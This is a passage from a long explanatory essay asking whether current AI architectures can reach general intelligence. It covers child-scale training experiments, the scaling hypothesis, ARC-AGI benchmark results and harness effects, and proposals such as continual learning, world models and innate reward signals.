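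The BabyLM Challenge has run this kind of experiment as an annual competition since 2023. Entrants train a model on up to 100 million words in the main track, or up to 10 million in a smaller track, which is about what Coral heard in a year. DonanımHaber describes BabyLM's word limit as the amount of language a ten-year-old has encountered. The organisers' standard dataset combines transcribed conversation, children's speech, film subtitles, books and simple encyclopaedia articles, so it matches a child's experience more closely in amount than in content.

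One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The toys on the shelf are broken" and "The toys on the shelf is broken". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The winner of the 2024 competition, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones. It scored about 86% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words, and 81% after training on 10 million. Individual people agree with the expected answers about 89% of the time.

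GPT-BERT did much worse on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world. An item might say that Ana is facing a door and turns left, and ask whether the door is now on her right or her left. GPT-BERT scored about 58% after training on 100 million words and 55% after 10 million. Guessing gives 50%, and people score about 95%. The rules of grammar appear in nearly every sentence, but people rarely say where a door is after someone has turned round, because anyone who has turned round already knows this.

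Adding pictures has not yet solved this. One track of the 2024 competition allowed models to learn from both text and captioned images, but no entry in that track beat the organisers' baseline models. The organisers also found that entries trained with more compute generally did better. From 2025 they limited models to ten passes through their data, partly to stop entrants from winning by training on the same text for longer.

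Models that score well on pairs of sentences may also differ in how they arrive at their answers. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues tested this in 2023 with English questions. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, a speaker moves "can" to the front, which gives "Can the boy who is smiling swim?" A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, would give "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" Both rules work for a short sentence such as "The boy can swim", and most questions children hear are short, yet children very rarely adopt the simpler rule.

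Yedetore and his colleagues trained transformers, and an older kind of network, on several million words of text from conversations with children. The networks predicted this kind of speech well, but when they had to form questions, their behaviour fitted the simpler, incorrect rule better than the correct one. Children draw different conclusions from similar words, perhaps because they have a bias towards sentence structure and the networks don't, or because understanding what the speaker means helps them.

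### Which abilities a child's data have been enough for

Trained on no more video than a child sees in three months, existing architectures have learned to track moving objects, judge depth, outline objects and predict the immediate result of a push. They can also match some common nouns to pictures, find words in clean speech and learn most of the grammar that standard tests cover. In each case, a generic network learned something useful from data that critics might have thought too poor to learn from. This counts against the view that such abilities must be innate, though it does not show that children acquire them in the same way.

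No network has yet learned a toddler's wider understanding from child-scale data. Networks score close to chance on tests of knowledge about everyday situations, and models that combine sight and speech do poorly with footage from real homes. DonanımHaber also reports Joshua Tenenbaum's view that current models are good at finding patterns but do not develop common sense, an understanding of social relationships or physical reasoning the way a baby does. The Zero-shot World Model is an exception for physical reasoning over a fraction of a second, but nobody has shown anything similar for reasoning about a minute-long sequence of events or what another person wants.

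These networks are also small, so some of their failures may be due to too little compute. Training one of the Princeton agents on 30 months of speech took 42 hours on a single chip that performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Carlsmith's best guess is that a child's brain works at about that rate. Over 30 months, the brain would therefore perform roughly 500 times as many operations as the chip did in training, though most of the brain's operations have nothing to do with speech.

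A larger gap is that the researchers tested each network only on the one group of abilities it had learned, which measures competence. A two-year-old can also work out what an unfamiliar toy does, or learn a new game after watching someone play it once. None of these studies trained a network on a child's experience and then tested whether it could learn a skill nobody had planned for, so the ability to learn new skills, which defines general intelligence, remains almost untested.

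## What current architectures have reached with far more data than a child

Most AI developers have trained transformers on as much data as they could get, rather than on the amount in one childhood, expecting this to produce general ability. If it does, an existing architecture is already sufficient for general intelligence, and its need for more data than a child only makes it more expensive to train.

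### The scaling hypothesis and the bitter lesson

The scaling hypothesis is that known architectures will become generally intelligent if developers make them large enough and train them on enough varied data. People often defend it by citing "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning.

Sutton argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power had beaten programs that relied on their designers' knowledge. Computing gets exponentially cheaper, but a researcher's understanding of chess doesn't grow at that rate. Building in that understanding is satisfying and helps at first, but it complicates the program and makes it harder to improve with more computing. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that keep improving. An essay on Econlib gives the example of AlphaZero, which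 learned chess and Go by playing against itself and surpassed earlier programs built on human expertise.

Sutton's bitter lesson favours simple, general software over detailed built-in knowledge, but it does not show that today's software is general enough. Somebody had to invent AlphaZero's way of learning, and a researcher can accept everything Sutton wrote while looking for a better learning algorithm.

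The scaling hypothesis became more plausible in 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of language models fell smoothly as parameters, data and compute increased, while details such as the number of layers mattered much less. A lower loss should bring wider abilities because text records so much of what people do. A network can make its first gains by learning spelling and common phrases, but the remaining errors are harder to remove. Being able to add helps it predict the digits after "3,417 + 2,586 =", and working out who committed the murder helps it predict the name after "the murderer was".

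But a network can also lower its loss by memorising, and sums make up only a tiny part of ordinary text. The argument therefore explains why scaling might produce general ability but doesn't show that it must.

### A second learner inside the trained model

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Tom Brown and his colleagues found that it could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. Given several English words with their French translations and then a new English word, it would give the French translation. Larger models benefited more from the examples. The model's parameters stayed fixed, so whatever it learned from the examples was held only in its calculations on that text.

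Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described one simple mechanism for in-context learning in 2022. Suppose a story contains an invented name, "Zorbel Plint". Nobody could predict "Plint" the first time. When "Zorbel" appears again, attention can find the earlier "Zorbel" and raise the probability of whatever followed it. The parameters contain only this general procedure, while the fact that "Plint" follows "Zorbel" comes from the story. Slow training has therefore produced a second way of learning that needs only one example.

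This second learner can infer rules as well as copy. Also in 2022, Shivam Garg and colleagues trained transformers on lists of numerical examples, each list following a different random linear rule. Given a new list, a trained network worked out the rule about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method, although nobody had programmed that method into it.

Allan Raventós and colleagues reported in 2023 that a network trained on only a few rules treated every new list as an example of one of those rules. When they trained it on enough different rules, it began to solve new ones. This supports the hope that varied data can create an ability to learn, though every new rule in this experiment was linear.

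### Why Chollet tests with so little knowledge

François Chollet's objection to the scaling hypothesis follows from his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. For a single task at a fixed level of skill, and leaving out some weights, his 2019 formula comes to:

GD / (P + E)

GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of a task's solution that a learner could not get just by finding the simplest solution to its practice problems. P is how much of the solution the learner had before it began, and E is how much relevant information it received while learning. Information that it fails to absorb and has to receive again counts twice. If two learners reach the same skill on a task with a GD of 0.5, and both start with a P of 0.1, one that needs an E of 0.9 scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5, while one that needs an E of 9.9 scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 9.9) = 0.05.

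Like Solomonoff's theory, the formula depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Nobody could measure how much a model trained on much of the internet has already learned about a given task, either. So Chollet invented new puzzles that require very little knowledge. In his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

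The only prior knowledge the puzzles require is simple geometry and what Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist and collide. If they required English or a knowledge of history, a language model would start ahead of most people, and its score would partly measure that head start. The test works even if Spelke is wrong that core knowledge is innate, as long as everyone who takes it has that knowledge by then.

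*ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced a harder set of the puzzles, reports that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score by any method on the original set rose only from 20% to about 34%. Scores rose quickly once systems adapted to each puzzle during the test, either by training further on its examples or by reasoning at length before answering.

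*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, cited scores below 20% on the harder set as a sign that broad knowledge and fluid reasoning are independent challenges. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on that set, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, replaced static puzzles with games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment to learn what the actions do, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

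The designers used no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and 110 are private. The private games are harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

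The score for a level is (h/a)², where h is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed it and a is the number the AI system took. A system that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking does not count as an action. The Foundation puts the best score at the launch in March 2026 at 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the best score as 0.37%, because the Foundation at first compared models with the second-best of ten players.

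Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only those that at least two completed, so humans can solve every game, but any one person might not. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the easier public set.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8% on the private games used for the leaderboard, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions and 99.9% under different ones.

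### What the two Astra scores measure

A model plays the game through a program called a harness, which shows it the game, carries out its actions, and determines what it can see of its own past. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the record when it grows too long.

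| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at its lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at its highest with the Standard harness. OpenAI had similarly found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and a summary of earlier moves. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest part of a long record. A model learns a game only in context, so between moves it lost most of what it had learned.

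Neither harness contains hints about the games. This makes the Provider Adapter different from a harness built at Duke University, which raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Chollet draws the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, rejecting harnesses made for the benchmark but accepting general settings that any customer can use.

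Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%, depending on the harness, so the gap between those scores is not progress over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for two models released within months of each other.

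The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models. It also tests part of memory, which is deciding what to write down, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had listed memory among the abilities the games were meant to require. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. If the aim is to judge a whole system, the harness is part of that system's software.

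With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people even when they succeeded. So in these games, a trained transformer learned from less new experience than typical successful players did.

The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

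### Is in-context learning what infants have?

Astra's success in unfamiliar games shows that in-context learning can produce new skills. In an earlier example, from 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and several hundred translated sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea and almost no presence on the internet. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that, for the models they tested, nearly all the benefit of such a book came from its example sentences, not its explanations of grammar. A student would probably get more out of the explanations than these models did.

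An infant learning its first language has no other language to rely on. Gemini could already use many languages and interpret grammar books, so it was closer to a linguist learning a new one. In-context learning is therefore weak evidence about whether a transformer could become competent from as little data as a child gets. It is still relevant to whether the trained model is now a general intelligence, because that depends on what the model can go on to learn, regardless of how much data it was trained on.

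A larger difference is that what a child learns at two helps it learn at three. In-context learning doesn't change a model's parameters, so the model starts the next conversation without what it learned unless someone saves notes. A few pages of notes are enough for a game about moving blocks, but they are less likely to be enough for a trade, which people take years to learn and can't fully put into words. The model would also have to reread the notes each time and would never get quicker at understanding them.

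The second learner inside a trained model can quickly learn a new, self-contained task, so it has some of the infant's capacity. But nobody has shown it accumulating skills over years, as every healthy child does.

### Mathematics, research and the newest models

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch page for the model, OpenAI claims that Astra scored 98%, which the company treats as the test's ceiling, and that Astra helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

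Success on such problems may not carry over to open-ended research. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models do best when they already know the subject well and an exact test can check their answers. FrontierMath problems meet both conditions, but open research questions often lack such a test, and part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer.

Developers have released stronger models since early October. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 on the newest version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Astra at 57. Gemini 4 Carbon also came first on a separate measure of factual knowledge and invented answers, but it scored only 54 on a scale from −100 to 100, so even the leading model still gets many facts wrong.

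### Could the scores come from practice on similar tasks?

A developer can prepare a model for a test without seeing its private puzzles. It can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the successful reasoning. The private puzzles will then resemble ones the model has trained on. The Foundation believes this happened with its first two tests, deliberately or not. While solving a puzzle made of plain numbers, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are the standard ARC colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither colours nor ARC.

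The newer games make such preparation harder but do not rule it out. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and it has not explained the model's improvement. The Decoder reports that on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one familiar kind of game before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games, but they come from one small benchmark and do not concern Astra.

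A recent change to the Artificial Analysis index raised the same suspicion about other models. Chinese open models fell by tens of per cent overnight when the index added many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* ("Google again has the best AI in the world"). They may have been trained too closely for the old tasks, or they may be weaker at ambiguous ones.

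A narrow system can also do fairly well on ARC. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small transformer from scratch on ARC puzzles alone, which took an hour and a half on one graphics card. He reports that it solved 44% of the original test's public puzzles. The model can handle only coloured grids, so a good ARC score cannot by itself establish general intelligence.

Astra's case is stronger because one model does well at unfamiliar games, advanced mathematics and programming. Practice on similar tasks could explain any one of these, but it could explain all of them only if developers had prepared the model for a very wide range of work. Such preparation might even produce a general ability to learn, as it did on a small scale with Raventós's linear rules. To find out, researchers need to keep testing models on kinds of task that their developers did not foresee.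 So far the results are uneven. The economist Joshua Gans, whose work Econlib discusses, calls this "artificial jagged intelligence". In his model, scaling improves average performance, but confident mistakes persist on tasks very close to ones the system does well.

### How much of the progress was scale

ARC Prize states on its website that "scaling alone will not produce general intelligence". Results on its own tests support this if scaling means only larger networks and more pre-training. The 10,000-fold increase in scale before 2024 barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the latest models do poorly on that test when they answer without reasoning first. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend. So the strictest form of the scaling hypothesis has failed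 on the evidence so far.

A looser form has done much better. Developers kept the transformer and trained it with reinforcement learning, an old and very general method. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of turning compute into data, because the model makes many attempts at a problem and trains on the successful ones. This works only if the model already has some chance of succeeding. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will produce about ten good examples in ten thousand attempts. If it never succeeds, developers have to pay experts to demonstrate solutions.

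Patel thinks data accounts for most of the recent progress, and he cites an estimate from Epoch that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. A competitor can collect a leading model's answers and train on them, but it cannot see that model's architecture or training methods. Patel reasons that catching up would take longer if hidden methods mattered most. The short gap is some evidence for his view, but methods also spread when researchers publish papers or change jobs.

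### A wasteful learner can still be general

Needing too much data is a serious fault under Chollet's definition, but it may not much limit what a finished system can do. Patel imagines a person who had to read every public program on GitHub, the main code-sharing website, before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would bother to train such a person, but a developer can train a model that way once and then use what it learned in billions of conversations. A billion-dollar training cost would then add less than a dollar to each conversation.

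One could compare pre-training to evolution and in-context learning to childhood. Evolution was even more wasteful than pre-training, yet nobody thinks children are less intelligent because of it. On this view, a trained model might be a general intelligence even though its training was very inefficient.

The comparison fails because the two processes pass on very different amounts of information. A leading model's parameters take up terabytes, far more than the genome, so they are not compact software, and a trained model is not evidence that a small program could reach general intelligence with only a child's data. The code that trained the model is compact, though, so if the model proved to be generally intelligent, it would still support the weaker claim that a compact program is enough when data and compute are plentiful.

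Wasteful training also works only for tasks that developers can foresee and collect data on. Patel accepts that this is often possible for common office tasks, but he thinks many jobs, including software engineering, regularly present problems unlike anything in the training data. For example, a new employee has to learn how a particular company works from a few colleagues and a few mistakes. Developers can't gather a million examples of that beforehand, so a model in the same job would have to learn it in context and find some way to retain what it learned.

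## Whether what is missing is one idea, several or none

People who agree that software, data and compute are enough for general intelligence still disagree about how many new ideas it will take to build a machine that can learn a new job on the spot and keep what it learned. Some think it will take one, some think several, and others think it will take only more of what developers already do.

To count as the one missing idea, a change should be short enough to explain in about a page and should help in every domain, from talking to handling objects. Adding it to an existing system, with nothing else new, should also close most of the gap between that system and a person. This last condition is hard to judge early on. Researchers knew about backpropagation by 1986, but it closed very little of the gap for another 25 years because nobody had the data or computers to make full use of it. A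 description of what the idea should achieve, such as "learn as efficiently as a child", does not count, because a programmer could not write code from it.

### One central idea

Steven Byrnes expects language models to be replaced by a new kind of AI, built on a compact algorithm that learns from scratch as he thinks the cortex does. In a February 2026 post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he predicts that such a system would not depend on training data for its abilities and would need "very little compute" to go from random settings to general intelligence. If he is right, the algorithm would count as one idea, though nobody has written it. On his account of the brain, the algorithm also needs a separate system of innate rewards to steer it, so one could count two ideas instead.

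David Deutsch thinks the missing piece is the ability to create new explanations. In his 2012 Aeon essay, reproduced by the Oxford Martin School, he writes that people do this by conjecture and criticism, guessing at an explanation, looking for what is wrong with it and guessing again. In a passage quoted in *Creative blocks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he says that only people have this ability and that nobody can specify it as they would other programs. A programmer can state in advance what a good chess move achieves, but not what an undiscovered explanation will contain. More recently, in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is mainly about choosing one's own motivations, so nobody can test for general intelligence as they would test software.

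Programmers can already write a loop that guesses and criticises. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in May 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic check scores the results, and the best versions are changed further. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. But people chose the problem and wrote the check, and Deutsch argues that a person does those things as well as guessing and criticising. His idea is a short description of what people do, but it does not yet give a mechanism that anyone could add to a machine.

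### A few ideas, or many parts

Ilya Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He did not believe a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thought the basic fault was that models generalise much worse than people. He did not say how many ideas are missing, and one could read him as expecting a single one.

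*AGI, ASI, A*I*, a collection of researchers' remarks, quotes Demis Hassabis as saying that "maybe there's one or two big innovations needed". He also says that his company splits its effort about equally between scaling and innovation, and he bets that general intelligence will take both. In his March 2024 interview, Yann LeCun named four abilities that language models lack or have only in a primitive form: understanding the physical world, remembering, reasoning and planning.

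The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the scaling hypothesis, wants broader changes to AI. In 2020 he called for systems that combine neural networks with symbols, large stores of knowledge, tools for reasoning and detailed internal models of the world. Joshua Tenenbaum similarly wants what he calls "a new computing stack", which MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences describes as blending neural networks with symbolic reasoning, probabilistic inference and interaction with the real world. In a 2017 paper, Tenenbaum, Brenden Lake and two colleagues listed what they thought machines needed, including an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, causal models, the ability to build new concepts from old ones, and learning how to learn.

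Part of this disagreement is about infants. If Elizabeth Spelke is right that infants have innate systems of core knowledge, researchers might have to build each of those systems. If a general learner can discover the same things from a few months of looking around, they need only the learner and its data.

### No missing idea, or none that matters

*AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, as saying that simply eyeballing the rate of progress suggests general intelligence by 2026 or 2027. He is extrapolating a trend, which does not explain why it should continue. The industry analysts at SemiAnalysis give a more detailed argument in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. They say OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. If that is right, scaling up one existing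 method produced much of what people had said would need new ideas.

Another possibility is that an idea is missing but models built without it could help find it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that a model would need millions of worked examples of every job, which might take decades to collect. It concludes that bottlenecks of this kind would slow rapid progress but not stop it from accelerating. On this view, models that learn wastefully could still become good enough at AI research to help find a less wasteful method.

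Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, seems to have taken both sides. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", as TIME reported. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes him telling a room of students about fourteen months later that he would bet on another new architecture, "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, is an older kind of network that reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size.

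Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* treats the second statement as an admission that the first was wrong. But Altman did not say that AGI depends on the new architecture. Someone can believe both that transformers will reach general intelligence and that a better architecture exists, just as propeller planes crossed the Atlantic long before jets did it faster. By Marcus's own account, Altman suggested using AI to help find the breakthrough, which implies some confidence in present models. Still, Altman's emphasis has changed, and his later remark fits poorly with the idea that only engineering remains.

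### What AI researchers said when asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, for a report on the future of the field. Of those who answered its question about AGI, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. The question covered every current approach, so the doubt is broader than The Decoder suggests in the title of its article on the survey, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

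The result is limited evidence. Respondents chose which themes to answer questions on, and AAAI warns that this could bias the results. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, for example. The panel behind the report worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new, and respondents may have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning was a "current approach". They were also not asked how many ideas were missing, though more than 60% thought human-level reasoning would need symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and logic. Francesca Rossi, who led the report, told Brodsky in *Beyond big models* that a language model might generate an answer while a symbolic component checked whether it made sense.

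### Continual learning

In an ordinary network the same parameters serve many skills, so training on a new skill changes numbers that the old ones depend on. Researchers call the damage catastrophic forgetting. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a way to limit it. After the network has learned task A, it learns task B by minimising

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_B is the loss on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, and θᵢ* is its value after task A. Fᵢ estimates how much task A depends on that parameter, and λ sets how strongly to protect the old skill. This is like attaching a spring to every parameter, with stiff springs on the ones that matter for task A. The method helped networks learn a series of video games, but each new task constrains more parameters and leaves less room to learn the next.

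A newer approach changes far fewer parameters. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then tested it on questions it could answer before. Its score dropped by 89% after ordinary training, but by 11% when training changed only a small set of memory parameters closely tied to the new facts.

Brains seem to divide the work of learning. James McClelland and colleagues proposed in 1995 that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores recent events quickly and replays them, so that the cortex can absorb them slowly without losing older knowledge. The Princeton learning agents also depended on replay. But children may need less of this system than one would expect. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus was damaged early in life. They could not reliably remember what had happened that day, yet they attended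 ordinary schools, and their speech, reading and factual knowledge were roughly normal. The Decoder lists the lack of human-like episodic memory (memory for particular events) among the AAAI report's criticisms of current systems. The three cases suggest that a learner can acquire a great deal of knowledge without much episodic memory.

Another option is to keep everything in the model's context. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the context's length. Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues proved in 2022 that no method can avoid this growth in general if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true. Processing the 200 million tokens that Patel estimates for a childhood would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ comparisons for each attention calculation in every layer. Developers can use approximations and notes, but then they again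 have to decide what to keep.

No system has yet been shown to accumulate skills over years, and one that did might still need as many attempts as before to learn each skill. Continual learning would therefore leave most of the gap in sample efficiency.

### World models

A world model predicts what will happen next, given the present situation and an action. A learner can use it to simulate actions before taking them. Meta's V-JEPA 2 controls a robot arm this way. The system turns the current camera image and a photograph of the goal into abstract descriptions. It then generates many possible sequences of arm movements, predicts the description each would lead to, and picks the sequence whose prediction is closest to the goal's description. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new camera image and repeats the process.

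In 2025, after pre-training on more than a million hours of video, this system learned to control robot arms from 62 hours of recordings of other robots. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new laboratories 65% to 80% of the time. Sixty-two hours is very little, but the million hours of video are far more than any child has lived. The task lasted only seconds, and for longer tasks people had to supply photographs of the intermediate steps.

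Infants act as if they make predictions. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson reported in 2015 that eleven-month-olds explored a toy more after seeing it do something apparently impossible. Babies who had seen it pass through a wall tended to bang it on a surface, while those who had seen it hover tended to drop it. This suggests that they noticed the failed prediction and tested the particular rule the toy had seemed to break.

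It is unclear whether world models require a new idea. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that a transformer trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello encoded the state of the board in its internal activity. When they altered that activity, its predicted moves changed to match the altered board. The Zero-shot World Model is also built on a transformer. Both cases suggest that existing architectures can learn models of small worlds if the training objective rewards it, but neither suggests that they can predict what happens in a kitchen over an afternoon.

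### Learning from one's own actions

Richard Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, argued in a 2025 essay that AI was entering an "era of experience". They want agents that live through a long stream of events, act on their surroundings and learn from consequences, instead of from human examples and judgements. The basic method of learning from consequences before the final result is known is temporal-difference learning. The learner keeps a forecast V(s) of the total reward it expects from situation s, and after each action it computes

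δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is any reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a toddler sets off across a room towards a toy, with a forecast of 0.5. One step later the way looks clear and the forecast is 0.8. If γ is close enough to 1 to ignore, δ is 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The learner raises its earlier forecast and becomes more likely to take that step again, before it has touched the toy. Sutskever has suggested that human emotions do something like this by telling people early whether they are on a good path.

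Toddlers' actions have plenty of consequences they can learn from. Karen Adolph and colleagues found in 2012 that children between 12 and 19 months took about 2,400 steps and fell 17 times an hour while playing freely. Toddlers also set their own goals. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Laura Schulz pointed out at the MIT symposium that nobody has ever told a toddler to put clothespins on a cat. Sutton goes further and doubts that imitation plays much part in how infants learn. That is hard to accept, because toddlers copied a demonstrated solution 86% of the time in the comparison with apes.

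Of all the candidates, reinforcement learning has produced the largest gains in working systems. Silver and Sutton describe how AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more through its own attempts. It later solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A computer can check a formal proof with certainty, but most of a child's attempts have no such check. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, adds that reinforcement learning began to work for language models partly because pre-training had made them good enough to succeed sometimes. The method is decades old, and the change was largely in the models it was applied to.

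AAAI's chapter on robots and other embodied systems also says action is useful for testing causal models, but it concedes that a body is not strictly necessary for this. A program without a body can also act on its environment, for example by running experiments on other programs.

### Reward functions shaped by evolution

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who heads Convergent Research, suggested in a December 2025 interview with Patel that AI researchers had paid too much attention to architectures and too little to objectives. A language model has one simple objective throughout pre-training, whereas the brain may have evolved many, each switched on at a suitable age.

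The difficulty is explaining how a genome could attach a reward to something it cannot specify, such as the respect of one's colleagues. Marblestone draws on Byrnes's account, in which an innate circuit in the brainstem might react to small scuttling shapes. The cortex learns to predict when that circuit will fire, and soon the word "spider" alone is enough for the prediction. A learned concept that the genome never specified now triggers the reaction. The reward for respect might develop the same way, starting from innate reactions to faces and tones of voice.

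Newborns do have suitable starting points. They turn more towards blobs arranged like a face than towards the same blobs upside down, which would give the cortex many examples of real faces. In 2012, Shimon Ullman and colleagues built a program based on a similar idea. It was given ordinary videos without labels, and its one built-in cue picked out moments when a moving thing made a still thing move. The moving thing is usually a hand, so the program learned to recognise hands from these moments. It then used hands to learn where people were looking, because people tend to look at what they are about to touch.

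That is good evidence that a tiny innate hint can make a hard problem easy, but it concerns only hands and gaze. Nobody has yet shown that a large set of evolved rewards makes a general learner much more efficient. Even if it does, it would be hard to say how many ideas are missing, because "steer learning with innate signals" is one idea, but a developer might have to discover hundreds of signals.

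### Causal and program-like models

Lake and Tenenbaum, with Ruslan Salakhutdinov, gave the best-known demonstration of this candidate in 2015. Their system learned handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets by treating each one as a small program for drawing it, with strokes made of simpler parts. It judged programs by Bayes' rule:

P(program | drawing) ∝ P(drawing | program) × P(program)

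The first factor on the right is how likely the program is to produce that drawing, and the second is how plausible the program was beforehand. The system had learned to judge that plausibility from other alphabets. After seeing one example of a character, it had to find another example of the same character among twenty different ones. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 8% for a neural network designed for the purpose. But its designers had built in the notion of a pen stroke, so it could not have learned to recognise a cup.

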